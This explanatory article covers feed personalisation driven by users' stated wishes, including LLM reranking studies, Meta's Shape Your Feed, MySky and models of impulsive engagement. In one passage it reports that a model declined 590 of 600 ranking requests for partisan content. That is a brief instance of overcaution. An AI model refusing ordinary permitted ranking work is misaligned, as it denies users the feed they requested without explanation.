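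The team built a chatbot that interviews users about the purpose of their feed, then its topics, then the qualities they want in a post. It gives examples and asks how important each answer is. One user first wrote a two-sentence request for unbiased, well-sourced news. The interview turned this request into a long specification with five levels of quality and a list of faults to penalise. The specification focused on the United States, favoured brief context and marked posts down for alarmist language.

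In the experiment, 400 participants first described a feed without help. Half then did the interview, while the other half wrote a second description using written advice about what to consider. The system used each person's two descriptions to build two feeds from a fixed collection of Bluesky posts, and the person compared them without knowing in advance which was which.

Of the people who did the interview, 48% preferred the feed it produced, 23% were neutral and 29% preferred the feed from their own first description. Those who had only the written advice were split almost evenly between the two feeds. Both groups had a second attempt, so that alone doesn't explain the interview's advantage. For the 29% who preferred their first feed, the longer specification from the interview may have included details that sounded sensible when the chatbot suggested them but didn't matter much to them,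 or excluded posts they would have enjoyed.

Popowski and colleagues also found that when they judged posts on all criteria in a single prompt, a post on a topic the user had ruled out could still get a high rating because it met the other criteria. They fixed this by first filtering posts for relevance and then rating the quality of those that remained. If a user asked for "thoughtful disagreement, less outrage, nothing about elections", the filter would remove even a thoughtful argument about elections before the quality rating.

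### One reranker with two objectives

Small additions to a prompt can change a feed substantially, even when the user's history and the available posts stay the same. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) measured this using 9,848 sequences of YouTube videos based on the viewing histories of 97 Americans. Each sequence contained ten watched videos and the 30 recommendations that YouTube then showed to an automated account with the same history.

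The team used three language models to reorder the recommendations: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the open-weight Qwen3.8. In one prompt, the team asked only for a close match to the person's recent viewing. In the other, it also asked for a wider range of topics and political views, and told the model to rank conspiratorial or extreme political content lower.

Most of the published results are for people whose recent viewing leaned right, because the data contained fewer left-leaning sequences. Each figure in the table is the probability that a video of the given kind ranks above a randomly chosen video of another kind, so 0.5 means the order favours neither kind.

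| Kind of video | YouTube's order | Personalisation only | Personalisation with extra aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiratorial or extreme | 0.48 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.24–0.43 |
| About the person's main recent topics | 0.51 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.54–0.55 |
| Most similar to what the person watched next | 0.50 | 0.58–0.63 | 0.51–0.55 |

When asked only to personalise, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.8 moved conspiratorial or extreme videos up, while GPT-5.6 Sol left them about where they were. All three also favoured videos that matched the person's politics. When the request included the extra aims, all three moved the conspiratorial or extreme videos down and favoured videos that matched the person's politics less.

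Adding the extra aims removed most of the improvement in similarity to what people watched next, and about half of the improvement in matching their recent topics. Ghasemian and colleagues point out that the results were still at least as good as YouTube's order. That is easy to achieve, since YouTube's order did about as well as chance on both measures, presumably because it optimises for other things. Although the prompt had asked for more diversity, the range of political views near the top was wider than with the personalisation prompt but no wider than in YouTube's order.

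No viewers saw the new orders, so the study doesn't show whether people would have liked them. The study used GPT-4o-mini to identify conspiratorial or extreme videos, but human judges agreed with its label for only 62% of the videos it flagged in a test set.

The results of a request for "thoughtful disagreement" also depend on whether the model gives more weight to a video's subject or its political side. Ghasemian and colleagues tested this with artificial histories in which every video covered one subject from one extreme. The models then ranked videos on the same subject from the opposite extreme against videos on other subjects from the person's own side. For abortion and immigration, the models ranked the same-subject videos higher, even though they came from the other side. For elections, they tended to favor videos from the person's own side. The team suggests that election videos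 overlap with many other subjects, which makes the topic a weaker guide for ranking.

When every available video covered the same subject, the models favoured the person's own side without being told to. Someone with a one-sided history who asks for the best arguments about immigration might therefore get mostly arguments they already agree with. Adding "including people I disagree with" might help, but the user would have to know to add it.

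Models can also refuse requests. GPT-5.6 Sol declined 590 of 600 when a third prompt explicitly asked for partisan content. A user who asked for conservative arguments about immigration could get a very different feed after the platform changed models, and might never learn why.

### Remarks about oneself and changes of wording

People often mention something about themselves when making a request. A user might write "I'm a young woman and I'd like more thoughtful disagreement", intending the first part only as background. *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (Gan and Dong, 2026) tests whether such remarks change recommendations.

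Researchers gave three language models lists of 25 films or songs that a person had liked and asked for new recommendations. They then repeated the request with one added sentence stating the person's gender, age group or both, such as "The user's profile: gender is female." The added sentence didn't ask the model to use that information. In a separate test, the researchers left out that sentence and reworded the request in three ways without changing its meaning.

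Gan and Dong measured how much each new list differed from the original on a scale from 0 (the same items in the same order) to 1 (no items in common). When only the wording of the request changed, the lists differed by 0.45 to 0.61 on average. For example, one version asked the model to "recommend" films the viewer was likely to enjoy, and another asked it to "choose" them. Some of the difference may be random, since the measure doesn't separate randomness from the effect of wording.

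The sentence about gender or age changed the lists slightly more than rewording did, by 0.027 to 0.076. In all six combinations of model and dataset, it also shifted the recommendations on average towards items especially popular with people of the stated gender or age. The person's history hadn't changed, so the models were partly replacing evidence about the individual with assumptions about the group.

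The effects could be smaller in a social media feed, because a system like Bonsai scores posts it has already collected, whereas the models in the experiment could name any film or song. The study also didn't test political requests or values. Designers still have reason to check whether a remark such as "I'm retired" changes scores for posts unrelated to retirement. Deleting these remarks would sometimes be wrong, because a nurse who mentions her job when asking for disagreement about hospital staffing may well want arguments from other nurses.

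### Correcting the model's interpretation

Users can fix a misunderstanding more easily if the system keeps a record they can edit. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes a log of each user's written instructions, with "up" and "down" controls beside them for when the feed changes too little or too much. The user could turn down "less outrage" if the angry nurse disappeared from the feed along with the insults. Meta's *Shape Your Feed* (2026) also keeps a written profile of each user's interests, which a language model uses to adjust the ranking.

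A log of what the user wrote would omit some of what the model added. Bonsai's include and limit lists show some of those additions, but several participants still couldn't tell which source a post came from, and their own instructions didn't explain the neutral posts. A fuller record would include the system's standing instructions, such as the one asking for diversity, and let the user switch them off.

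Showing the user examples would help too, because people can often judge a post more easily than they can write a rule. Before building the feed, the system could show the user the essay about outrage and the nurse's complaint and ask whether they want to see posts like these. It could choose examples by scoring posts against several rewordings of the request and picking the posts whose scores vary most.

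## How users' wishes compete with engagement on a working platform

Bonsai and Alexandria only need to serve the person using them. Facebook and X also want people to come back often and see advertisements, so they are unlikely to let a user's request alone determine the order of the feed. They can instead let the request change part of the existing system and combine the result with predicted engagement. How much difference the user sees depends on which part of the system the request affects and how much weight it gets there.

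### Posts the system never found

Engineers can most easily account for a user's wishes at the end of the process, because they can add a re-ranker there without rebuilding the earlier stages. But the wishes have the least effect there. X, for example, keeps 50 posts after scoring and shows 35, so a re-ranker could put the 50 in any order but leave out only 15. If two of the 50 were caring, the feed would contain at most two caring posts, however high the user set the Caring slider.

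Requests to see less of something can hit the same limit. If 20 of the 50 posts were boasts, the re-ranker would have only 30 others to fill 35 places, so at least five boasts would stay.

Re-ranking a few thousand candidates would give the system more choice, but it would cost much more if a language model had to read every post. It still couldn't recover posts that the first stage missed. The man who thanked his friends for driving him to chemotherapy may have posted in a neighbourhood group that the user never opens. If the system looks for candidates only in groups the user visits often, it never scores his post, so no weight can move it up. The system would have to search for additional posts that fit the request.

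### Shape Your Feed, step by step

Meta's engineers designed Shape Your Feed to add posts to the candidates as well as reorder them, while leaving the platform's normal ranking model in place. As *Shape Your Feed* explains, the system works in six steps:

1. The user taps a suggested reason on a post, chooses or types preferences on a settings page, or talks to Meta's AI assistant.
2. A language model updates a written profile of the user's likes and dislikes and how strong they are. It merges similar wishes, strengthens those that keep coming up, removes contradictions and adds related interests.
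3. For each new interest, the system searches the platform's posts, uses a small model to predict how likely the user is to engage with each result, and stores the top ones.
4. The system adds some of these stored posts to the normal candidates, and a language model scores how well every post matches the profile. Posts that match an interest get positive scores, and posts that match a dislike get negative ones.
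5. The system removes every post that scores below a threshold, a step called pruning.
6. It combines each remaining post's match score with the normal engagement prediction and sorts the posts by the result.

The last step uses this formula:

final score = α · match + (1 − α) · engagement

The blend weight, α, is the share of a post's score that comes from how well it matches the user's stated wishes. If α is 0, the order depends only on engagement, and if α is 1, it depends only on the match. The system can also attach a short explanation to the top posts, saying that they appear because the user asked for more of a topic.

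Several of these steps work better for interests than for values. The system describes a post to the language model by converting stored data, such as the post's topics and details about its creator, into words. That is probably enough to recognise a cooking video. But a video of volunteers making soup for a shelter and one of a chef showing off an award could have very similar descriptions, even though the first is about caring and the second is about status.

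The search in the third step runs only when the user adds something they like. "Less status-seeking" would not trigger a search, so the system could prune boasts or move them down but wouldn't look for replacements. "More caring" would trigger one, but engagement would already influence the results. If the search found a quiet thank-you note and a tearful charity video, the small model would favour whichever the user was more likely to engage with. If it stored only the video, raising α later would not bring back the note.

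The written profile can also add related interests that the user didn't mention. This helps someone who asks for baking and would enjoy posts about sourdough. But if someone asks for caring, the model might add charity or volunteering when the user wanted to see friends being kind to each other.

The need for speed also limits the scoring. Meta's engineers chose Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model, because a version almost nine times larger was too slow. They first trained it on labels from larger models, then on a mix of those models' judgements and users' actions, such as dismissing a post. It scores a whole list of posts at once in about a third of a second. Much of this happens alongside other work, so the full system adds only 0.043% to the feed's critical path, the steps that determine how long the user waits.

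The model correctly judged whether a post matched the user's profile in 95.8% of 1,029 examples that people had labelled. High accuracy was easy to reach because most of the posts didn't match. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a program that always answered "no match" would have been right about 91% of the time. The model found about three-quarters of the posts that did match, and about a quarter of the posts it counted as matches didn't match.

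Meta's ordinary ranking signals would have been a poor substitute for the profile. The platform already predicted how likely each user was to press "Show More" or "Show Less" on a post. The engineers compared the 90th percentile of those predictions for posts that matched users' profiles and posts that didn't. For "Show Less", it was 0.208 for matching posts and 0.199 for the others, so the prediction was slightly higher for posts that fitted users' stated wishes. "Show More" distinguished the two groups somewhat better, at 0.289 for matching posts and 0.212 for the others.

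### What the blend weight does to the order

The four posts from the earlier example show how α changes a feed. A is the man thanking his friends, B is the runner with a personal best, C is the lavish promotion party and D is the photo of cocktails on a beach. The user raised Caring and Achievement and lowered Pleasure, which gave the posts totals of 4.5, 4, 2 and −3. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, these totals become 1, 0.93, 0.67 and 0. Suppose the platform predicts engagement of 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, which makes D, the post the user wants least, the one they are most likely to click.

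| Post | Match | Engagement | Score at α = 0.2 | Score at α = 0.5 | Score at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.93 | 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| D | 0 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.18 |

At α = 0.2, the order is D, C, B, A, the same as for engagement alone, even though the system has included the user's stated wishes in every score. At α = 0.5, the order is C, B, A, D. The cocktails (D) drop to the bottom. The party (C) comes first because it does fairly well on both measures, even though the user had asked for less pleasure.

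A ranks above B only when α is above 0.6. A leads by 0.07 on match and B leads by 0.1 on engagement, so match needs about one and a half times the weight of engagement to put A ahead. Above that point, the feed returns to the user's own order: A, B, C, D.

Pruning can matter more than α. D, the cocktails post, had a negative total before rescaling. If the system removed every post with a negative total, as Shape Your Feed could with a threshold of zero, D would disappear whatever the value of α, and the order at α = 0.2 would be C, B, A. Even when α is small, a user who wants the beach photos gone may therefore get their wish much more fully than one who wants more thank-you notes, because liked posts still have to compete on engagement.

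The effect of α also depends on the scales of the two scores. Suppose the platform predicts the probability of a comment, which is usually low, and the four posts get 0.02, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09. These scores vary so little that the feed follows the user's order whenever α is above about 0.13. An α of 0.5 would give the user almost complete control in this feed but not in the first one. A platform could therefore truthfully tell users that their wishes make up half the score without telling them much about what they will see.

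*Shape Your Feed* doesn't give the value of α or the pruning threshold that Meta used. It also doesn't describe how the engineers put the match scores and engagement predictions on comparable scales. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Meta's system would put A first.

### What Meta's live test measured

Meta's engineers tested the system on a random sample of adult users in the US and Canada for several months, to let the novelty wear off. They limited the test to one way of giving feedback, buttons that a language model wrote for each post, offering reasons based on the post's topic or style. The control group had the normal ranking and fixed options such as "spam". When people saw both kinds of button side by side, they chose the tailored ones 76% of the time.

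The engineers gave another group the new buttons without the rest of the system, to separate the effect of the buttons from the effect of the ranking. The table shows changes relative to the normal feed.

| Measure | New buttons only | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the interface | +3.30% | +2.90% |
| Dismissed posts | +0.68% (not significant) | −1.70% |
| Disliked posts | −0.13% (not significant) | −2.74% |
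| New-interest consumption | −0.029% (not significant) | +0.16% |

The buttons alone got people to give more feedback but didn't significantly improve what they saw. The gains appeared only when the system used that feedback to change the feed, so a platform can't expect much from better buttons unless it also uses the feedback in ranking.

The improvements were small on average. Users disliked about 973 posts for every 1,000 they would otherwise have disliked. But the average probably includes many people who never used the buttons and whose feeds stayed mostly the same. Meta's engineers acknowledge that few users give explicit feedback. If those who did were responsible for one dislike in 20, their dislikes would have to fall by more than half to produce the overall drop. The paper doesn't report their results separately, so the effect on them could be anywhere from modest to large.

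The test also can't show which part of the system helped, because people with the full system got all of the changes at once. The engineers credit pruning and re-ranking for the fall in dislikes, and the added candidates for the rise in new interests, which is plausible.

The system accepts typed requests, but the test used only buttons, so it provides no evidence about how well the system handles typed ones. A button saying that a user is tired of celebrity diets is much easier to act on than a sentence asking for less status-seeking. The measures don't cover values either. A fall in dislikes suggests that people saw fewer posts they objected to, but the engineers didn't report asking anyone whether the feed was closer to what they wanted.

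### MySky's open settings

MySky users can see and change the blend weight themselves. The feed runs on Bluesky and has more than 60,000 daily users, according to AT Protocol. Its settings panel covers the sources of posts, the ranking and the rules for variety.

The source settings give users some control over which posts enter the ranking, which a late re-ranker can't change. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) shows a panel with 30% of posts from accounts the user follows, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics the user has liked, and 25% from popular posts across the network. Raising one share lowers the others, so MySky's users have to decide what to give up, whereas the value sliders that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested moved independently and let users ask for more of everything. MySky's users can also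 choose how far back the feed draws posts from, from a few hours to a week.

These shares control where the posts come from but not what they express. Someone looking for caring posts might raise the share from friends, which would help only if their friends write caring posts. MySky's builders plan to let users describe an ideal feed in their own words, with a language model scoring each post against the description.

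MySky ranks posts by combining an engagement score with a score for how "constructive" a post is, each counting for half by default. The engagement score predicts how likely the user is to like, share or comment on the post. A constructive post contains reasoned argument, personal experience, curiosity, respect or a real attempt to communicate across differences. Stray describes this as a form of bridging, which favours content that people on different sides of a divide appreciate.

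Users can decide how much constructiveness counts, but only as the builders define it, and that definition fits some wishes better than others. The economists who each concede a point about rent control would probably score well. So might a polite, thoughtful essay about how its writer became rich, because it contains both argument and personal experience. A user who wanted less status-seeking would have no slider for it, and turning up constructiveness could move the essay higher. A friend's photo captioned "Thank you all for the soup" has hardly any of the listed qualities, although it is the kind of post that someone asking for more caring wants to see.

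The single score also combines qualities that can conflict. The nurse who writes angrily about a patient the hospital turned away describes personal experience but shows little respect for the hospital's managers. The user can't tell the system which quality matters more.

DiResta and Kramer stress the "tremendous power in default settings". MySky's builders choose the blend weight for any user who never opens the panel. MySky's announcements don't include how many of its 60,000 daily users have changed their settings, but the influence of Alexandria's opening screen suggests that many people stay close to what they see first. A default of 0.5 could therefore affect more feeds than users' own changes do.

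Defaults are unavoidable, since a feed has to start with some order. Unlike Facebook, MySky shows users what its builders chose and lets them reverse it. Users can turn constructiveness down to get something close to an ordinary engagement feed, or turn engagement down and rank mostly by constructiveness. But these users chose to add MySky to Bluesky, so they are probably more interested in how feeds work than most people. A daily user count also doesn't show that they like the default.

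### What the large platforms accept

In the past few years, the largest platforms have given users more ways to state their wishes, most of which cover interests. Facebook started in October 2022 by adding "Show more" and "Show less" buttons to posts, which it has since renamed "Interested" and "Not interested", according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). These buttons can't record why someone liked or disliked a post. A person who taps "Not interested" on the chef's award video may be tired of cooking, of that chef or of boasting.

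Facebook's newer tool, "Your Algorithm", shows users a list of topics it has inferred from their behaviour and lets them add or remove topics. In October 2026, Facebook added a chatbot that accepts requests in ordinary language. It also began asking some people who tap "Interested" or "Not interested" what they had liked or disliked (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). Their answers could distinguish between the three reasons for rejecting the chef. According to Facebook, changes take effect immediately in the main feed and in Reels, its short videos.

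The effect may weaken over time. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, reports that new interests get extra weight only for a limited period. This makes sense for a new hobby, because the user has no history of clicks on it at first, and their later behaviour can show whether the interest was real. But someone who asked for more caring content and kept clicking on quarrels might find that the request slowly lost its effect.

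Threads, Meta's text-based network, has a tool designed for short-term wishes. Users write a public post that begins with "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of, and their feed changes for three days. The examples in Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) are a live basketball game, a television show the user hasn't caught up on, and podcasts. Three days is about right for avoiding spoilers, but a user who wants the feed to reflect a lasting value, such as caring, would have to repeat the request more than a hundred times a year.

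A Dear Algo request is also public, which would discourage people who feel uneasy about a wish, such as wanting to see less about a war. But users can repost someone else's request to apply it to their own feed, so if one person found wording that reliably produced a kinder feed, others could reuse it.

Instagram introduced its own version of Your Algorithm, also based on topics, for Reels in December 2025. Meta's *User Control*, updated in March 2026, groups the settings across the company's apps into controls for content, interactions with other accounts and time spent, with no group for values.

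Outside Meta, users mostly have to adjust their feeds by choosing topics or reacting to single posts. X lets people mark posts as "not interested", mute or block accounts, and switch between the "For You" and "Following" feeds. YouTube users can mark a video as "Not interested" or tell the site not to recommend a channel. In November 2025, TikTok announced a slider for AI-generated videos, adding to its sliders for subjects such as dance and sports.

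A user can type "more caring, less status-seeking" into Facebook's chatbot or a Dear Algo post, but neither announcement explains what the system would do with the request. It might look for generous behaviour, or it might add "kindness" to a list of topics and show the user inspirational quotes. The second is more likely, given Meta's examples and its topic lists. The user could check if the tool showed how it had recorded the request.

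### What a platform gains and loses

A platform has several reasons to keep α low. Its advertising income depends on how much people use it. It also has far more data on engagement than on users' requests. Meta (2022) noted that likes and other interactions provide billions of examples, while its Show more and Show less buttons provided far fewer. A model trained on scarce feedback can make poor predictions for most users, and users may blame the platform even when it has done what they asked. Following users' wishes can also reduce usage. The New York Times reported in November 2020 that when Facebook first demoted posts that users had rated "bad for the world", people opened the site less often, so Facebook switched to demoting such posts less strongly.

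MySky aims to improve feeds, but engagement still makes up half of its score by default. Stray (2026) writes in *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms* that the project needs real users, so its algorithm has to be one that people want to use. DiResta and Kramer point out that dropping ranking altogether in favor of a chronological feed favors whoever posts most often and makes it hard to discover new people.

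The commercial argument for listening to users depends on the difference between engagement and retention, which is whether people keep coming back. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, grew out of a one-day workshop with people from industry and universities. They argue that platforms rank by predicted engagement because it helps retain users, but that adding other signals, such as survey answers and users' own controls, could benefit both platforms and society.

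An invented example shows how a platform could miss the benefit. Suppose people use an engagement-ranked feed for 30 minutes a day, and 10% of the remaining users leave each month. With a feed that follows their stated wishes more closely, they use it for 25 minutes a day, but only 5% leave each month. For every 100 people who started, the daily totals would be:

| Time since the start | Engagement feed | Feed closer to stated wishes |
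|---|---|---|
| Start | 3,000 minutes | 2,500 minutes |
| 3 months | 2,187 minutes | 2,143 minutes |
| 4 months | 1,968 minutes | 2,036 minutes |
| 12 months | 847 minutes | 1,351 minutes |

The engagement feed would get more use in a two-week experiment, but the feed based on stated wishes would get more from the fourth month onwards. This result depends entirely on the assumed rates. If following stated wishes cut daily use without affecting how many people left, the engagement feed would always get more use.

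Meta's test ran long enough to pick up some of this effect, but *Shape Your Feed* doesn't report time spent, return visits or advertising income. Fewer dislikes might make people stay longer, and a 0.16% rise in new-interest consumption suggests that the system didn't simply narrow people's feeds. Neither result shows that Meta would earn more by raising α. The very small delay weakens the practical objection that language models are too slow to use in a feed.

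What people write can also be more useful per person than what they click. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues gave a language model people's past reviews, along with descriptions of products on Amazon or books on Goodreads. They compared its recommendations with those of collaborative filtering, a standard method that learns from many users' choices. Without any training on this task, the language model did about as well as collaborative filtering trained on around a million interactions, though the number ranged from 300,000 to 10 million across six datasets. Combining both kinds of information worked better than using either alone.

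The team suggests that a review can describe qualities that many items share, while a click records a single choice. Someone who writes that they love novels about difficult families gives the system information about thousands of books. A user who writes "I like people who admit they were wrong" could similarly give it information about many posts.

Written preferences would help a new platform more than an established one. A small competitor with few clicks could use them to make decent recommendations from the start, whereas Meta already has billions of interactions and would gain less. Reviews also differ from wishes about a feed, because people write them about things they have already chosen to buy or read. The study measured how well written preferences predicted people's choices. A platform could use them to make its engagement predictions more accurate without giving users' wishes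 any weight when they conflict with likely clicks.

Outside pressure can also change what a platform is willing to do. DiResta and Kramer note that Meta had argued for years that making its apps much safer and less toxic would break them, but agreed to new features and settings for teenagers when almost all US state attorneys general challenged it.

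## What to do when behaviour contradicts stated values

A user might ask for less outrage, then spend the next month opening most of the posts expressing outrage that still reach the feed. An engagement ranker would give the clicks more weight than the request, even though the clicks have several possible explanations that call for different responses.

The ranker may have caused part of the contradiction. Suppose a user asks for less outrage, and the system blends that request with predicted engagement. An outraged post then reaches the top only when the system predicts that the user is especially likely to open it. A high opening rate for these posts is partly due to how the system chose them, so it is weak evidence that the user no longer wants less outrage.

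### Five explanations for the same clicks

A user who asks for less outrage may mean it and still give in to furious posts, which philosophers call weakness of will. The user wants to read the posts but wishes they didn't want to. That wish is a second-order desire, a desire about one's own desires. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on authenticity, argues that recommenders frustrate second-order desires because they rely on behaviour, which reveals little about such desires. It also argues that recommendations can help people understand themselves by making them question who they are. For example, someone might ask for less outrage because they were unpleasantly surprised to see a feed full of quarrels.

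The user may also have changed their mind. Someone who wanted a calm feed in spring may want to follow angry political arguments once an election starts.

A user's clicks may also contradict a request because the request was badly worded. Someone who asked for less outrage might have been tired of insults but still want to read a nurse's angry post about a hospital. In that case, the clicks show what the user meant by "outrage".

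The system may also have misread the clicks. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, points out that people finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them, or because they want to check whether a claim is true. Watch time alone can't reliably distinguish between these reasons.

Finally, the user may have meant the request as an aspiration, without expecting it to apply to every session. People who want to eat better still have cake at birthdays, and they don't want others to assume they have given up.

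| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness of will | The user regrets the time afterwards, or leaves as soon as something interrupts the scrolling | Keep the setting or strengthen it |
| Changed mind | The user searches for such posts and, when asked later, still wants them | Change the setting |
| Badly worded request | The user approves of some outraged posts and rejects others that share a feature, such as insults | Narrow the definition of outrage |
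| Misread click | The user opens the post and then hides it, or replies to object | Stop counting the click as approval |
| Aspiration | The user opens such posts only at certain times, without regret, and wants to keep the setting | Keep the setting and offer a temporary pause |

Some evidence suggests that misread clicks are common, at least for replies. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the study that compared X's "For You" and "Following" feeds, also correlated people's own values with the values in the posts they engaged with. The average correlation was 0.41 among Democrats and 0.28 among Republicans for reposts, and 0.25 and 0.22 for likes, but −0.07 and 0.06 for replies, probably because people often reply to argue.

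The sample was small, at 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Only about 65 of these actions (6.8%) were replies. If the pattern holds, a system meant to detect whether someone has really changed their mind about outrage should give more weight to their reposts than to their replies, whereas X's ranking formula gives more weight to replies.

### Two selves sharing one feed

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model weakness of will mathematically. They compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A host who sees the bowl empty might refill it. That would be fine if it had held salad, but the guest who ate the chips is hoping the host will take the bowl away.

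In the model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self gets an average value v from each post until it has had enough, and after each post it wants to continue with probability q. For each post, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. The impulsive self ignores all this. With probability p, a post triggers it, and the user moves on to the next post without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness".

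On average, the user wants to read 1/(1 − q) posts. Once the reflective self has had enough, the impulsive self keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) posts, which cost time and bring no benefit. This gives:

posts read = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose each post gives the user 2 units of value and takes away 1, and the user wants to read ten posts, so q is 0.9. The table shows what happens as the posts become more moreish, and compares this with a feed that keeps the user interested for longer.

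| Feed | Posts wanted | Extra posts | Posts read | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts never hook the user | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Posts hook the user 80% of the time | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Posts hook the user 90% of the time | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| Posts hook the user 95% of the time | 10 | 19 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |
| Posts stay interesting for longer and never hook the user | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 |

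A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish the two feeds with 14 posts, although one benefits the user more than twice as much as the other. If it keeps making posts more moreish, engagement will rise until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues assume the platform is trying to make users happy, so in their model the harm comes from misreading behaviour and would occur even without advertising.

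Moreish posts can be worth reading, such as a gripping investigation into a scandal. Suppose that each post's value rises from 2 towards 3 as its chance of hooking the user rises from 0 towards 1. The user benefits most when posts hook them about 68% of the time, which leads them to read about 12 posts. Engagement peaks when they read about 30 posts, at which point they get no net benefit.

A feed that mixes two kinds of post behaves like a feed with a single kind, whose parameters are the average of the two, weighted by their shares of the feed. If outraged posts hook a user 90% of the time and other posts 50% of the time, an even mix leads to an average of 2.3 unwanted posts per session. Cutting the outraged posts to a quarter of the feed reduces this to 1.5. This makes the user better off as long as the outraged posts aren't worth much more to them than the others.

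Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to find out which kind of content a platform has:

- Surveys can ask how satisfied people are after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but also moreish.
- The platform can ask how long people wanted to stay and compare this with how long they did. In the feed of 14 posts with 80% hooking, the answer would be four posts too long.
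- It can insert a break. If many users leave straight afterwards, the posts before it were probably keeping them there on impulse.
- It can watch return visits. Longer sessions combined with fewer people opening the app suggest that the content is moreish and not worth much.

Each of these could be applied to outraged posts separately. But reducing regret shouldn't be the goal in itself, since someone who never opens the app regrets no time spent on it.

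This simple model treats the reflective self's wishes as the user's real ones, so it presupposes which self's preferences should count. It also assumes that users can predict how much they will benefit from a visit and that their tastes stay the same. It therefore explains weakness of will well but can't account for users changing their minds. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) describes a later two-system model whose hidden parameters researchers can estimate from people's choices. But even a good estimate of an impulse's strength wouldn't show whether the user wanted help resisting it.

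### What Twitter users said they wanted

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether engagement ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. They judged the author's emotions and said whether they wanted to see similar tweets. If a tweet was political, they also judged whether it was hostile to the left or the right and said how it made them feel about each side.

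Compared with the chronological feed, Twitter's algorithm raised anger in tweets by 0.47 standard deviations. It raised partisanship and hostility between the political sides by 0.24 each, and made readers feel worse about the other side by 0.17. Participants wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more overall (by 0.06), but its political tweets less (by 0.18). These differences are small to moderate. The chronological feed came from accounts the participants had chosen to follow, so their choice of accounts can't fully explain the differences.

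The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets. Each tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, and the feed showed the ten highest-scoring tweets. A fourth feed used the same scores but took half a point off hostile tweets. The averages below come from the supplement to the preprint by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023).

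| Measure | Chronological | Twitter's algorithm | Stated preference | Stated preference, hostile tweets marked down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to see such tweets (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Author's anger (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Tweets hostile to a political side | 8.5% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Feeling about the other side after reading (−2 to 2) | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.10 |

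The high scores for wanted tweets in the last two columns are expected, because the researchers used those same answers to choose the tweets. Ranking by stated preference removed most of the anger that Twitter's algorithm had added, but the resulting feed was still slightly more hostile than the chronological one. The difference was 0.045 standard deviations, which is small but statistically significant.

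People also tolerated hostility towards their opponents much more than hostility towards their own side. Compared with Twitter's algorithm, the stated-preference feed reduced hostility almost entirely by removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents made up 34% of political tweets with Twitter's algorithm and 33% with stated preferences. The stated-preference feed also had the fewest tweets from the other side.

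A user who asks for less outrage may therefore still say they want an angry tweet by an ally. Their statement about the feed in general then conflicts with their statement about a particular tweet, with no click involved. The fourth feed shows one way to handle this. It gave a hostile tweet that the user wanted a score of 0.5, which was still higher than the score of any tweet the user was indifferent to, so the penalty mostly decided the order of tweets the user wanted equally. The share of political tweets that attacked the user's opponents fell to 17%, and users got just as many tweets they wanted.

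Each stated-preference feed filled its ten places from only about 18 different tweets, because the two original feeds overlapped, and Twitter's algorithm had picked more than half of those tweets. Polite tweets from the other political side were probably rare in such a small set, but a platform could search more widely for them. About 77% of participants leaned left. The study also captured their feeds only at particular moments, so it can't show how people or creators would adapt to such a feed over time.

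*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* suggests that people don't always exclude opposing political views. In the study, 20 young adults put together an ideal news feed and kept about as broad a political mix as an engagement-ranked feed. But they were choosing for an imaginary person, from 15 posts that the researchers had balanced, so the Twitter audit is better evidence of what people choose for themselves.

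### The case against trusting statements

Economists have traditionally trusted people's choices more than their stated preferences, partly because stated preferences may not predict behaviour. People may describe themselves too favourably. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which reviews this research, notes that stated preferences tend to reflect ideals, intentions and socially acceptable answers. For example, a user might ask for less outrage in their feed because it sounds sensible.

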